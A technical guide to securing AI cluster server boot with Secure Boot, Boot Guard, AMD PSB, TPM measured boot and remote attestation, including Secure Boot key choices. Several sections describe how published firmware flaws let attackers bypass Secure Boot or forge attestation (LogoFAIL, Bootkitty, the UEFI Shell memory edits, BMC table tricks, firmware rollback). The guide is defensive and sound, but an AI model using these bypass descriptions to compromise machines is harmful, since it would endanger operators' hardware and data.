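# Secure boot, measured boot and TPM attestation of cluster nodes

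## What happens when a cluster node starts, and what has to be proved

Secure Boot, measured boot and remote attestation are used to control which software a computer runs as it starts, and to prove to another machine what ran. Secure Boot blocks unapproved boot code. Measured boot lets the code run and records it in a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Remote attestation lets a second machine check that record and decide how far to trust the first. Many ordinary laptops support all three. They matter to AI clusters because a cluster server (a "node") often restarts unattended and within minutes requests model weights, training data, or credentials for other systems, all of which are worth stealing.

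The operator cannot rely on the running operating system to report whether the node has been tampered with. Firmware and the boot loader run first, and whoever controls them can change the kernel as it loads, including the parts that would report the change. So the evidence has to come from earlier in the start-up, and from hardware that the operating system does not control.

### Hashes, signatures and the TPM

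A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the common SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so a hash identifies one exact file. A digital signature identifies who approved a file. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A vendor's signature stays mathematically valid even after the vendor discovers a security hole in the program, so a vulnerable release from five years ago still passes the signature check.

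The TPM is a chip, or a firmware service with the same interface, that holds private keys and a set of registers, usually 24, called Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software can record a boot measurement in a PCR only by "extending" the register, which combines a new hash with the value already there, so a program that runs later cannot undo an earlier entry. On request, the TPM signs the register values to produce a signed statement called a quote. The system also keeps an event log, a readable list of the individual measurements. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference description of attestation, notes that a TPM collects nothing on its own and that another component has to supply the measurements.

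Some component must therefore supply the first measurement, and nothing has checked that component. Engineers call it a root of trust. It is usually code fixed in the processor or in a separate chip, and the buyer mostly has to rely on the manufacturer's assurances about it.

### From power-on to the first job

NVIDIA's DGX B200 is an example of an eight-GPU server. According to NVIDIA, it has two 56-core Intel Xeon processors, eight B200 GPUs with 1,440 GB of memory in total, two switch chips that connect the GPUs, eight network cards for traffic between nodes, and two BlueField-3 cards (network cards with their own processors) for storage and management. Many of these parts run their own firmware, so starting the server means starting a couple of dozen small computers. The Xeons' boot record covers only some of them.

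The baseboard management controller (BMC) starts before the Xeons. It is a small computer on the mainboard that runs whenever the machine has power, and administrators can manage the server remotely through its dedicated network port. A compromised BMC is already running when the rest of the boot sequence starts, which is a good reason to follow NVIDIA's *Security* page for the machine and put the BMC on a separate management network behind a firewall.

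Next, something should check the main firmware before the Xeons execute it. Google's *Titan hardware chip* describes a chip that blocks the processor's access to its boot firmware until verification succeeds, and only then releases the processor from reset. NVIDIA's firmware guide for the B200 lists separate "EROT" (external root of trust) firmware for the BMC and for the main firmware, which suggests a similar design. Intel's Boot Guard, which is built into the processor, uses a start-up module to verify the first block of firmware, measure it into the TPM, or both, depending on the policy. NVIDIA offers its 2026 eight-GPU platform, HGX Rubin NVL8, with either x86 processors or its own Vera processors, so a procedure for Boot Guard will not work on every node in a mixed cluster.

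The UEFI firmware, the mainboard software that initialises the hardware and finds something to boot, then takes over. *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), divides the whole start-up into six phases. The security phase (SEC) sets up basic resources. Secure Boot begins to work in the pre-initialisation phase (PEI). The driver phase (DXE) brings up storage, graphics and networking, and boot device selection (BDS) picks a partition to start from. The last two phases are the boot loader and the kernel.

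Option ROMs, which run during the driver phase, are firmware that an expansion card carries and the host's processor runs, typically so that the machine can use the card before an operating system is running. Secure Boot can check them, but the NSA warns that a "fast boot" setting may skip components that the machine uses often or that have not changed. If Secure Boot refuses an option ROM, the machine may carry on without whatever the card would have provided. This is harmless for a spare storage controller, but it prevents a node from booting over the network card it was meant to use.

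An option ROM also contains only the part of a card's code that the host runs. The GPU or network card itself runs separate firmware. When Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues (2019) built a prototype cloud called Bolted, described in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud*, they found no standardised, implemented way for an outsider to check this firmware. The host can now request measurements of the firmware from cards that support a protocol called SPDM. *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, part of TianoCore's documentation for its open-source UEFI firmware code base, describes how the host can add these measurements to the TPM's record.

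On Linux the boot loader generally comes in two parts. Shim, a small program signed by Microsoft, starts first and loads GRUB, which loads the kernel. Each program hashes, or measures, the next before handing over control. According to NVIDIA's manual for its InfiniBand switches, which also run Linux, UEFI measures shim, shim measures GRUB, and GRUB measures the kernel.

The kernel also receives a command line and an initial file system at this point. The command line is a string of options, some of which switch protections off. The initial file system is a small archive of drivers and scripts that the kernel needs before it can mount its real disk. In a conventional Linux installation the vendor's signature covers neither, since the machine assembles its own initial file system after installation. Measured boot covers more, because GRUB records every command it executes and the kernel command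 line as entered, according to TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains*.

The GPU driver loads last. It runs inside the kernel with full privileges and controls the hardware that will hold the model's weights, so a malicious driver is about as bad as a malicious kernel. Whether the driver must be signed depends on the kernel's configuration. The container software and monitoring tools then start. Finally, the node responds to the job scheduler, the program that hands out work, and its GPUs pass their health tests, but a node with a compromised boot loader can pass those tests too.

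### Blocking and recording

Secure Boot is the usual form of verified boot, in which each boot stage checks the next against lists of approved and revoked signers and hashes, and refuses to run it if the check fails. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) distinguishes this from measured boot by timing. With verified boot, the machine checks code before running it, while measured boot collects evidence for someone else to judge afterwards and does not by itself stop malicious firmware from taking control.

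Verified boot stops Bootkitty, which the security company ESET (2024) identified as the first UEFI bootkit aimed at Linux. A bootkit is malware that runs before the operating system. Bootkitty patches the kernel before the kernel runs, disabling its signature checks. ESET judged it a proof of concept that works on only a few Ubuntu versions and saw no sign of its use in real attacks. Bootkitty is signed with a self-signed certificate, so a machine with Secure Boot on and only the default certificates will not run it. A machine with measured boot alone would run it. The log would contain its hash, and a careful verifier would then deny the node any weights, but the attacker would already control the server and everything the server can reach without anyone's permission. On a DGX B200, that could include about 30 TB of cache drives if nobody has locked them.

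Secure Boot can accept an old, vulnerable boot loader because its signature is genuine. Several generations of GRUB contained a flaw known as BootHole that let a malformed configuration file run arbitrary code during boot. An attacker who puts one of those versions back on the disk gets past Secure Boot unless the machine's revocation list covers it, and the NSA notes that some older machines lacked the memory to hold all the revocations. Measured boot detects the substitution because the old file has a different hash. Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the security documentation of a widely used open-source attestation service, recommends comparing the boot loader's hash with a list of current versions instead of relying on Secure Boot. A policy that checks only that Secure Boot was on and whose certificate approved the loader could well accept the old file, since the signer may be the same.

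Either mechanism can be on without the other. Secure Boot cannot prove its state to an outside party, though the TPM can record its settings. The NSA also describes administrators who mistakenly take working TPM attestation as proof that Secure Boot is on. A cluster that holds valuable weights has good reason to run both.

Measured boot has its own weakness because it relies on programs to write the log correctly. Replaying the log against the PCRs shows whether anyone has altered an entry, but not whether every component made one. Lacko and Švenda found that no scalable, reliable check for such omissions yet existed. By intercepting traffic between a virtual machine and a software TPM, they detected inconsistent measurements in systemd, which starts services on most Linux systems.

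### Who checks, and what they release

Remote attestation involves three parties. The node (the "attester" in Birkholz and colleagues' vocabulary) produces evidence, here a quote and an event log. The verifier compares the evidence with the measurements it expects (the "reference values") and issues a result. The relying party, which in a cluster might be a key server, a credential store or the scheduler, acts on the result. Birkholz and colleagues give a use case close to this one, in which a service holds a machine-learning model and releases the model or its decryption key only after the requesting device has passed attestation.

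The messages can travel in two ways. In the "passport" arrangement, the node sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a result, and presents that result to the services it needs. In the "background-check" arrangement, the node gives its evidence to the service, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. The passport arrangement saves work when a node deals with many services, but the result can go stale while the node holds it. The background check needs the verifier for every request, so a verifier outage can keep healthy nodes from starting work.

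The operator has to decide whether to release weights, credentials or data to this node now. Google's production machines use credentials to authenticate to one another. Google seals these credentials to a policy of allowed firmware and software versions, which measured boot enforces. The check belongs at release because release is hard to undo. An operator can revoke a credential after a later failure, but cannot recall weights that someone has already copied.

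A failed comparison needs interpreting. TianoCore's *Overview* of firmware measurement gives examples. If only the configuration measurements differ, somebody has changed the firmware settings. If the firmware code differs but the Secure Boot policy matches, somebody has updated the firmware. The operator's own staff may well have made that update, so a verifier that treats every difference as an attack will eventually shut out a whole rack after routine maintenance. Keylime's threat model counts a wrongful failure, like a wrongful pass, as a successful attack, because other systems may act on the result and fail in turn.

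### Four attackers

**Someone with root on a node** has full administrative control of its operating system, perhaps through a stolen account or an escape from a container. Keylime assumes roughly this attacker, who controls the node's files and memory and the network, but not the verifier or the components that make and certify the measurements. The attacker would tamper with the boot process to keep access to the node, since a modified boot loader can survive a reinstallation of the operating system that leaves the boot partition alone. Boot checks are good at catching such a change at the next start, but they are much weaker against an attacker who breaks in after a clean boot and changes nothing on disk, because the boot measurements still describe the clean boot.

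Someone on the provisioning network can reach nodes while they fetch their boot loader and system image, and may be able to send them different software. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues single out the period between a server's first boot and the point when all its defences are in place. Bolted keeps the node in an "airlock", an isolated network, until attestation succeeds. The node joins the tenant's other machines and receives keys for disk and network encryption only after that.

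**Someone with physical access**, such as a technician or a thief, is the hardest of the four to deal with, and Bolted and Keylime both exclude most of what this person can do from their threat models. Bolted trusts the cloud provider to guard the building. This is a large exclusion, because Lacko and Švenda cite demonstrations in which researchers with hardware access reset a separate TPM chip and fed it measurements that hid what had really booted. The TPM on the DGX B200 is also a replaceable part. NVIDIA's *Trusted Platform Module Replacement* describes the swap as a service procedure that involves shutting down the machine, sliding out the motherboard tray and lifting one module out of the way. TPMs built into the processor package don't expose a connection that can be tampered with in this way, though researchers have attacked firmware TPMs by manipulating the power supply.

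**A previous tenant** of a rented physical server may have left something in its firmware that wiping the disks would not remove. NVIDIA does not allow unsigned firmware to be installed on the DGX B200, which makes this harder, but a flaw in signed firmware may open another way in. The current tenant may also leave data in memory or on the drives for the next one to find. Checking at every handover need not be slow. Bolted could allocate and provision a server in about three minutes, and attestation added roughly a quarter to the provisioning time. NVIDIA designs its DGX SuperPOD clusters for a single tenant with many users, so there the "previous tenant" is whoever last had root on the machine, such as another project, a test laboratory or a repair depot.

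### The tasks in order

1. Have the processor or a separate chip check the UEFI firmware before it runs, and keep that firmware patched.
2. Decide whose keys Secure Boot accepts, enrol them, and confirm that enforcement is on.
3. Revoke vulnerable boot loaders and replace expired certificates.
4. Sign the GPU driver, so that nobody has to turn Secure Boot off to load it.
5. Secure the network boot path, and isolate each node until it passes.
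6. Measure every stage into the TPM and establish the expected values.
7. Decide whether to restart the measurement after the firmware has run.
8. Tie each TPM to a known machine and obtain fresh quotes from it.
9. Release disk keys, credentials and model keys only to nodes that pass.
10. Run the verifier for the whole fleet, with a plan for updates and outages.
11. For rented virtual machines, find out which of these steps the provider controls.
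12. Monitor what runs after boot.

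## Checking the firmware from the processor, and the flaws that get past the check

Secure Boot is part of the UEFI firmware. Its code for comparing a boot loader's signature with the approved list is stored in a flash chip on the mainboard, and anyone who can rewrite that chip can make the comparison always succeed. The altered firmware would still report that Secure Boot is on. According to *Intel® Boot Guard*, a guide for firmware developers, Secure Boot implicitly trusts the manufacturer's firmware, and a better design has a smaller component verify that firmware first.

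This smaller component is Boot Guard on Intel servers and Platform Secure Boot (PSB) on servers with AMD's EPYC processors. Both verify only the beginning of the firmware and leave the rest to code from the server maker.

### Intel Boot Guard

The chain begins in the processor's microcode, the low-level code with which Intel implements some of the processor's functions.

1. The microcode loads a small program, the authenticated code module (ACM), from flash into memory inside the processor. Intel signs the module, and the processor contains a hash of the matching public key, so the microcode can check the signature before the module runs.
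2. The ACM reads another hash from fuses in the chipset. The server maker burned it in at the factory, and it identifies the maker's own key. Nobody can change it afterwards.
3. With that hash the ACM checks the key manifest, a signed file in flash that lists the keys allowed to sign the boot policy.
4. With one of those keys it checks the boot policy manifest, which contains the hash of the initial boot block, the first part of the UEFI firmware.
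5. The ACM hashes the initial boot block, compares the result with the manifest and hands over control if the two agree.
6. The initial boot block verifies the rest of the firmware, in whatever format the server maker has chosen.

The ACM stops at the initial boot block because verifying the entire image would take too long.

The maker also fuses a profile that determines what happens when a check fails. Profile 5 verifies and measures the initial boot block and halts the machine on failure. Profile 4 verifies and halts but measures nothing. Profile 3 verifies and measures without halting, so whoever reads the TPM has to decide how to respond to a failure. If a vendor says that "Boot Guard is on", the operator should ask which profile is set.

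When an ACM measures the initial boot block, it puts the hash into PCR 0, the first of the TPM's registers, before the processor executes any firmware, as coreboot's *Intel Trusted Execution Technology* describes. This order matters because if the firmware made its own first measurement, an altered version could supply the hash of the original.

The guide's rules for developers close some less obvious gaps. Verification must happen on every boot path, including wake from sleep, firmware update and recovery. Once memory is working, the machine must run the boot block from its copy in memory rather than from flash, presumably because someone could change the flash after the check but before the code runs.

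The fused hash is the strength of this design, but it also means that a leaked top-level key stays valid for the life of the board. A server maker can replace either manifest with a firmware update, but not the hash. Such keys have leaked several times. The Linux firmware updater fwupd can read a machine's Boot Guard key and compare it with the leaked ones, according to fwupd's *Plugin* page for Intel's management interface.

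The ACM is also software and can contain bugs. Intel (2024) describes several measures that make them harder to exploit, such as keeping a second copy of each return address and comparing the two when a function ends. Intel has also added a manifest signature scheme that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Server makers can use it alongside RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, and Intel recommends using both where silicon holds the key hash and some customers still need the older schemes.

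### AMD Platform Secure Boot

In an AMD machine, a small ARM processor called the AMD Secure Processor (formerly the Platform Security Processor) starts before the main cores. According to *Exploring AMD Platform Secure Boot* (2024), the security consultancy IOActive's analysis of machines on sale, this processor first compares AMD's root signing key with a hash in its own hardware. It then uses the root key to verify the computer maker's signing key, and the maker's key to verify the firmware's SEC and PEI phases. The main cores start only after these checks. A maker-specific module in the PEI phase must then verify the DXE phase.

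The processor's fuses record the vendor, the model, a revision number for revoking old signing keys, a bit that enables PSB, and a lock. If the firmware includes PSB support, the machine burns these fuses automatically the first time it starts. IOActive also found that setting the lock while the enable bit is zero keeps PSB off permanently. An attacker could do this to keep a machine open to altered firmware.

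Boot Guard's key hash is in the chipset on the mainboard, while AMD's fuses are in the processor, so an AMD chip stays bound to one vendor when it is moved to another board. ServeTheHome's *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost* explains that the first server maker effectively ties the processor to its brand, and the chip loses much of its resale value. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs* confirmed the practice on Lenovo's EPYC servers after a reader bought Lenovo workstations and discovered that their processors were locked too. A cluster operator with servers from two vendors therefore can't pool used EPYC chips as spares. A new replacement has blank fuses, and the first PSB-enabled firmware it runs will set them, so a processor swap is a good time to check the configuration again.

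### Finding out whether the check is on

On Linux, fwupd can produce a security report for the machine it runs on. The example in *The Dasharo Path to HSI-3* (2025), by the firmware company 3mdeb, has separate lines for whether Boot Guard is enabled, whether its ACM is protected and whether its fuse is valid. Another line confirms that the event log reproduces the value in PCR 0. The tests follow the public *Host Security ID Specification* by Hughes, Limonciello and colleagues, who warn that it is incomplete and may contain errors.

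The report can err harmlessly by understating a machine's protection. fwupd reads the Boot Guard state from registers of Intel's Management Engine, another small processor in the chipset. 3mdeb (2025), in slides for the Linux Plumbers Conference, notes that the register layout varies between versions, and that the test fails on a machine with the Management Engine disabled even though Boot Guard still works.

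AMD servers are harder to assess. A Linux file shows whether the processor has been fused against tampering, but it is less specific than the PSB registers IOActive decoded, which contain the enable bit, the lock and a status code that is zero when there are no errors. IOActive added support for reading these registers to Platbox, a free tool. In an announcement for a conference talk, 3mdeb (2026) says AMD server hardware poses distinct challenges for the automated tests, which were developed mostly on Intel machines.

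All of these tools run under the operating system of the machine they check, so someone with root could falsify the results. It makes sense to run them on delivery, from the operator's own image, and again after a repair. The tools also only read settings and don't test whether the protection works. To test it, an operator could put a slightly altered firmware image on one sample server and confirm that the server does not start, with a flash programmer at hand to restore the original firmware.

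Almost none of the systems IOActive tested had PSB enabled. The firmware images lacked the signing key and signature that PSB needs, so the makers had probably left the feature out at build time. Acer replied that PSB was optional on its consumer machine and that Secure Boot already protected it, but Secure Boot assumes that the firmware is authentic, which is what PSB is meant to check. Lenovo said that PSB had been standard on its consumer laptops since 2022 but that enabling it on older ones might frustrate customers. Huawei had no plan to change anything and asked IOActive not to publish.

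The machines IOActive names are laptops, and I would not assume the result applies to EPYC servers. The complaints about locked EPYC processors suggest that at least some server makers do burn the fuses.

 

On a Lenovo ThinkPad P16s, one of the few laptops with PSB on, AMD's part of the chain worked, but Lenovo's list of protected regions omitted a volume of DXE code. The list itself also lay outside the signed area. IOActive replaced a driver in the omitted volume, and the laptop ran the replacement. Lenovo has since issued firmware updates.

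### LogoFAIL: a picture that nobody signed

Even when the check covers all of the firmware, it only proves who built it. *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) draws on the security company Binarly's collection of 80,000 UEFI images and reports at least one high-severity vulnerability in 98% of the firmware released in 2025, though the average number per image is falling.

LogoFAIL, which Binarly published in December 2023, is a set of such vulnerabilities in the code that displays the maker's logo during start-up. Most computer makers build on UEFI code from AMI, Insyde or Phoenix, and all three companies included parsers for image formats such as BMP, GIF and JPEG. In Binarly's *Finding LogoFAIL* (2023), automated tests with malformed images produced 29 distinct crashes, 15 of which could probably be exploited to run code. Some parsers also crashed on valid pictures from the internet.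 One flaw is in AMI's PNG parser, where a very large image width makes a size calculation wrap round to a small number, so the parser reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it.

A logo inside the signed firmware is safe from tampering, but some manufacturers let customers choose their own. The firmware then reads the logo from the disk's boot partition or from a settings variable, and Boot Guard and PSB cover neither. An attacker with administrator rights on the operating system can put a malicious image in either place. Binarly demonstrated this on a machine with Secure Boot and Boot Guard enabled, and its code ran in the DXE phase after a restart.

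Whether a vulnerable parser is dangerous depends on whether an attacker can feed it a picture, and the vendors differ a great deal on this:

| Vendor | Devices checked | With a vulnerable parser | Exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 5,382 | 4,225 | 0 |
| HP | 3,312 | 940 | 0 |
| Acer | 2,218 | 614 | 139 |
| Lenovo | 1,707 | 421 | 241 |
| Dell | 1,420 | 526 | 0 |
| Gigabyte | 1,329 | 1,273 | 0 |
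| Intel | 132 | 72 | 51 |

Dell offers no logo customisation and protects the logo with Boot Guard, so even someone with a flash programmer cannot replace it. The zeros for other vendors give less assurance, because a physical attack remains possible where Boot Guard does not cover the logo, and on some machines an attacker can put a picture into an unsigned part of a firmware update.

Measured boot does little to catch a LogoFAIL attack. The attacker need not change any program, unlike someone who reinstalls an old GRUB, and the payload runs after the firmware's measurements. Binarly's *The Far-Reaching Consequences of LogoFAIL* (2023) concludes that existing measurements miss the attack. The log still identifies the firmware version, so a verifier can refuse every node with the flawed parser, whether or not it has been attacked. This is probably the best use of measurement here.

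The repair requires AMI, Insyde and Phoenix to correct their code, each computer maker to build new firmware for each model, and the operator to install it. Six months after disclosure, Binarly was still detecting unfixed devices daily. In November 2024 Binarly's *LogoFAIL Exploited to Deploy Bootkitty, the First UEFI Bootkit for Linux* connected the flaw to Bootkitty, the proof-of-concept bootkit that ESET had just described. An unpatched logo parser lets Bootkitty get past Secure Boot, which would otherwise block it.

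### The UEFI Shell: a memory editor inside signed firmware

The UEFI Shell is a command line that runs before the operating system. Technicians use it for diagnostics, and some of its commands can change any location in memory. Many makers include it in their signed firmware and remove its boot entry when Secure Boot is on. Stas Lyakhov of the security company Eclypsium found that this removal can fail, and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, published the finding on 8 September 2026. CERT/CC's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash can be used to bypass* (2026) explains that an attacker who reaches the shell can overwrite Secure Boot's values in memory and then start unapproved software.

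The cause and the access an attacker needs depend on the firmware. According to GIGABYTE's *Security Advisory — Secure Boot Bypass via AMI Aptio UEFI BDS Module* (2026), the clean-up in AMI's code does not always delete redundant shell entries, and an attacker needs root on the operating system to create them. Insyde told CERT/CC that most of its customers leave the shell out of the area that Secure Boot exempts from signature checks, but that some had included it.

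Cisco's variant is easier to exploit. Cisco left the shell and its memory commands available as a boot option on its UCS servers, and an attacker needs only a valid account with the "user" or "admin" role, or physical access. The affected models include AI servers: the C885A M8, which Cisco sells for model training with eight NVIDIA or AMD GPUs, and the C880A M8, which Cisco lists with eight NVIDIA B300s. Cisco knew of working demonstration code but no malicious use.

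The boot record should contain some trace of this attack. Firmware that follows the usual measurement rules records the boot entries and the launch of the shell before the shell can run any command. Later entries are less trustworthy because the shell can edit the measuring code in memory. The recorded Secure Boot setting would still be "on", since the attacker changes only the working copy in memory, not the stored setting. A verifier that checks only that setting would therefore admit the node, while one that checks the boot entries and every launched program has a fair chance of detecting the attack.

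The Cisco servers have no workaround and need new firmware, which removes the memory-changing commands while Secure Boot is on. When Cisco published its advisory, a fixed release was available for the C880A, and others were due in September for the C885A and in October for the C845A, another affected GPU server. OpenCVE's *UEFI BIOS embedded Shell can be used to bypass Secure Boot* (2026) lists the fixed versions for four release lines of Insyde's firmware, but computer makers still have to build these fixes into their products. GIGABYTE's list of repaired platforms covers desktop and workstation boards. On the day CERT/CC published its notice, 16 of the 22 companies in it had the status "unknown", including Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo and Supermicro, so their customers had to ask them whether their products were affected.

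An Insyde flaw from 2025 lets attackers bypass Secure Boot without a shell. The firmware accepted a certificate from a settings variable that an administrator could write from the running system, so CERT/CC warned that attackers could insert their own certificate and sign their own boot loader. The measurements are more reliable in this case because the firmware is unaltered and hashes the boot loader before running it, so the log would contain an unfamiliar hash. The remedy is again a firmware update from the computer maker.

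### Flaws in the processors that start first

The BMC, which starts first, can usually write to the flash chip that holds the UEFI firmware. Supermicro needed three fixes to make its BMCs reject forged firmware. Each firmware image contains a table of its regions, and the BMC used that table to decide which regions to verify, so an attacker could supply a misleading table. Supermicro released the first fix in January 2025. Matrosov and Pagani's team bypassed it and the second fix, released in September 2025, before Supermicro released the third in January 2026.

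Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* rates the last pair of flaws as high severity. An attacker needs administrator rights on the BMC but can exploit the flaws over the network. The main processor's TPM record normally contains nothing about BMC firmware, so a node with a forged BMC image could pass attestation indefinitely. The fix is a separate BMC update for each board model, which a routine BIOS update may not include. Matrosov and Pagani add that Supermicro did not replace the signing keys on the two boards they examined, so the old, vulnerable images still have valid signatures. Other changes currently prevent a downgrade to them.

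In May 2026 AMD (2026) disclosed a comparable flaw in its security processor, found by researchers at ETH Zurich. The flaw might let a host administrator run code inside the security processor on several EPYC generations. AMD had sent fixes to server makers in November and December 2025, and Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3030, May 2026* (2026) announced BIOS updates in May 2026. An attack on a running machine would not change the boot measurements, but a verifier could again use them to reject old BIOS versions.

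Flaws in old firmware remain dangerous after an update if an attacker can put the old version back. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, restored an early firmware version on a server with an EPYC 7003 processor and used a flaw from 2021 to run their own code on its security processor. They got the necessary write access to the flash chip through the BMC. AMD had protected the processor's sensitive fuses against reading but not properly against writing, which let them recover the secret from which the processor derives its attestation keys. With that secret, an attacker can forge a report of any firmware version for AMD's encrypted virtual machines (SEV-SNP), so an outdated machine can appear fully updated to a verifier.

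In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, AMD responds that firmware released since 2021 blocks the initial attack. That is true while a machine runs the newer firmware, but Shen and Qin's attacker replaces it. Preventing writes to the flash chip is therefore as important as updating the firmware. AMD recommends such controls for a related line of workstation processors, and Dasharo's *AMD platform security features* documents one on a current EPYC board, where the security processor enforces the write protection.

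Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026) describes another case of rollback, in which returning to firmware from before a 2024 patch re-exposes an old flaw in the security processor. The attack requires physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* dates its first mitigations to 2 December 2025, eight months before Supermicro's bulletin, although Supermicro may have shipped some of the fixed BIOS versions earlier. An operator who waits for the server maker's announcement before scheduling an update could be eight months behind AMD.

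## Choosing and enrolling the Secure Boot keys

Even genuine, patched firmware relies on four Secure Boot lists to determine whose boot programs it will run. The server maker fills these lists at the factory, and on a typical server they allow Windows, the mainstream Linux distributions and much other software that a training cluster will never use.

### What each key may change

| List | Contents | Who usually controls it | What its keys or entries can do |
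|---|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | One certificate | The server maker | Sign changes to all four lists |
| Key exchange keys (KEK) | A few certificates | The server maker and Microsoft | Sign changes to db and dbx |
| db | Certificates of approved signers, hashes of single files | Microsoft, the server maker, some software vendors | Approve a boot program |
| dbx | Revoked certificates and hashes | Mostly Microsoft | Block a boot program |

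Firmware runs a boot loader only if db contains a matching certificate or hash, so a signature made with the PK or KEK is not enough by itself. However, anyone who holds either private key can add a certificate or hash to db, which is why both keys need more protection than the keys that sign boot files.

Before running a boot file, the firmware computes its hash and reads the certificates attached to its signatures. It checks dbx first and rejects the file if it finds the hash or a certificate from the signing chain there. Otherwise it looks for a match in db. If it finds none, it doesn't run the file and tries the next boot option.

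A file may carry several signatures. The UEFI Forum's *Secure Boot and Driver Signing*, part of the industry specification, requires only one of them to match db, but a single revoked signature blocks the file. An operator who adds a signature to a vendor's boot loader should therefore consider removing the vendor's signature, because a later revocation of the vendor's certificate will otherwise block the operator's copy too.

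Glasklar Teknik's *So you want to dabble with custom Secure Boot keys?* explains that the lists are in a writable region of the firmware's flash chip. The operating system can read them but can normally change them only with an authenticated update, signed by a key higher in the hierarchy. An attacker with root can therefore copy a malicious boot loader to the disk but cannot approve it.

The exception is setup mode, which applies while the machine has no PK. The firmware then accepts changes to any of the lists without checking who signed them. Enrolling a PK switches the machine from setup mode to user mode. The specification requires this switch to happen immediately, but according to *Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI) Secure Boot*, most firmware waits for the next restart.

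In user mode, a program that runs before the operating system takes over can switch the machine to audit mode, which clears the PK and runs every boot file regardless of its signature. Deployed mode prevents this, and leaving it requires either the PK's private half or a secure method specific to the server maker. The UEFI Forum also warns that a management processor such as the BMC can become a way around Secure Boot. If the BMC can rewrite the lists, anyone with its administrator password has as much control over Secure Boot as the holder of the PK's private half.

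### Microsoft's third-party authority, shim and Machine Owner Keys

Server makers cannot ship firmware with the keys of every operating system, so nearly all of them rely on Microsoft. Microsoft signs Windows under one certificate authority (a key whose certificate vouches for other signers) and other companies' boot software under another, usually called the third-party authority. Linux distributors depend on the third-party authority because almost every server already has it in db.

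Without shim, a distributor would have to send Microsoft every new version of GRUB to sign. Shim contains the distributor's certificate, and Microsoft signs only shim. The firmware checks shim against dbx and db. Shim then checks GRUB against the distributor's certificate, and GRUB uses shim's code to check the kernel. The distributor can therefore release a new kernel without waiting for Microsoft to sign it.

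Shim also keeps a list of Machine Owner Keys (MOKs), which allow the machine to load kernels and drivers that its owner has signed, and a matching list of exclusions. To add a MOK, an administrator submits the certificate with a one-time password, restarts the machine and confirms the request on a screen that appears before Linux starts. This stops an intruder who has root but no console access from adding a key. It also makes MOKs tedious to enroll on a large cluster, since each node needs its own confirmation. A MOK cannot be used to authorize anything the firmware runs before shim, such as an option ROM.

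The third-party authority approves much besides shim, including disk encryption products, firmware utilities and drivers for plug-in video cards, according to Microsoft. The NSA says that submissions must pass tests of quality, safety and compatibility, but signed programs with serious flaws still appear. A talk at the security conference LABScon (2025) presented a method for finding such programs, and legitimate tools that an attacker can misuse, among the modules that real firmware trusts. The authority's signature is valid on any machine with the default lists, so a GPU server will run a flawed utility that a company wrote for its own laptops.

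### Three choices for a cluster

The vendor's default keys keep out unsigned boot code and self-signed malware such as Bootkitty. They need almost no upkeep, and option ROMs from mainstream card makers should load. However, an attacker who controls network boot can, without breaking Secure Boot, start a node with a genuine copy of another Linux distribution and put any script in its unsigned initial file system.

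An operator can add its own certificate to db and keep Microsoft's. The node can then run a custom kernel with Secure Boot on, and option ROMs load as before. The operator has to guard a signing key and sign each release. The node still accepts everything the defaults allow, because adding an entry to db doesn't remove any. Removing the Windows certificates, as some Linux operators do, slightly reduces what the node accepts.

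If only the operator's keys are enrolled, the node refuses every boot loader that the operator has not approved, including the vulnerable ones that Microsoft has signed. This takes considerable work because the operator must sign all rescue images, vendor diagnostics and firmware update tools. The operator must also sign each dbx update, since the firmware no longer accepts Microsoft's signature. A replacement mainboard arrives with factory keys, which someone must change to match the rest of the rack.

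The main practical risk of removing Microsoft's certificates is that the firmware will refuse option ROMs that only Microsoft has signed. It may exempt drivers in the system flash, but not the ROM on a network card, and a node cannot boot over a card whose ROM is refused. A refused GPU ROM probably matters less on a compute node, where the BMC provides the display and the Linux driver sets up the GPU later, but this needs testing on each model. The operator can approve a ROM by adding its hash to db. A firmware update for the card may change that hash, so the new hash has to be in db before the update reaches the node.

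SecurityWeek reported that the NSA's *UEFI Secure Boot Customization* (2020) advises administrators to customise Secure Boot rather than disable it when something is incompatible. Customising is easier for a cluster that starts one known image on thousands of similar machines than for an office of assorted laptops.

### The 2023 certificates separate cards from boot loaders

Until recently, an operator could not trust Microsoft's certificate for the option ROMs on cards without also trusting it for third-party boot loaders, because a single certificate, issued in 2011, covered both. When Microsoft replaced its expiring certificates, it issued a separate one for each use. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) gives the purpose of each new certificate. The last column of the table below applies those purposes to a Linux GPU node with an operator-signed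 boot loader.

| Certificate in db | What it approves | Needed on the node? |
|---|---|---|
| Windows UEFI CA 2023 | The Windows boot loader | No |
| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | Third-party boot loaders and option ROMs | Only for cards without a 2023 signature |
| Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 | Third-party boot loaders, including shim | No |
| Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 | Third-party option ROMs | Yes, for cards signed with it |
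| Server maker's certificate | Some firmware updates and tools | Often |
| Operator's certificate | The operator's boot files | Yes |

This arrangement gives most of the protection of enrolling only the operator's keys, and recent cards still work. The operator can keep using shim by signing it with its own key. The benefit disappears if the 2011 certificate stays in db, because the firmware will still accept every third-party boot loader signed under it. For an older card, adding the hash of its ROM to db or installing newer card firmware is therefore better than keeping the 2011 certificate for the whole node.

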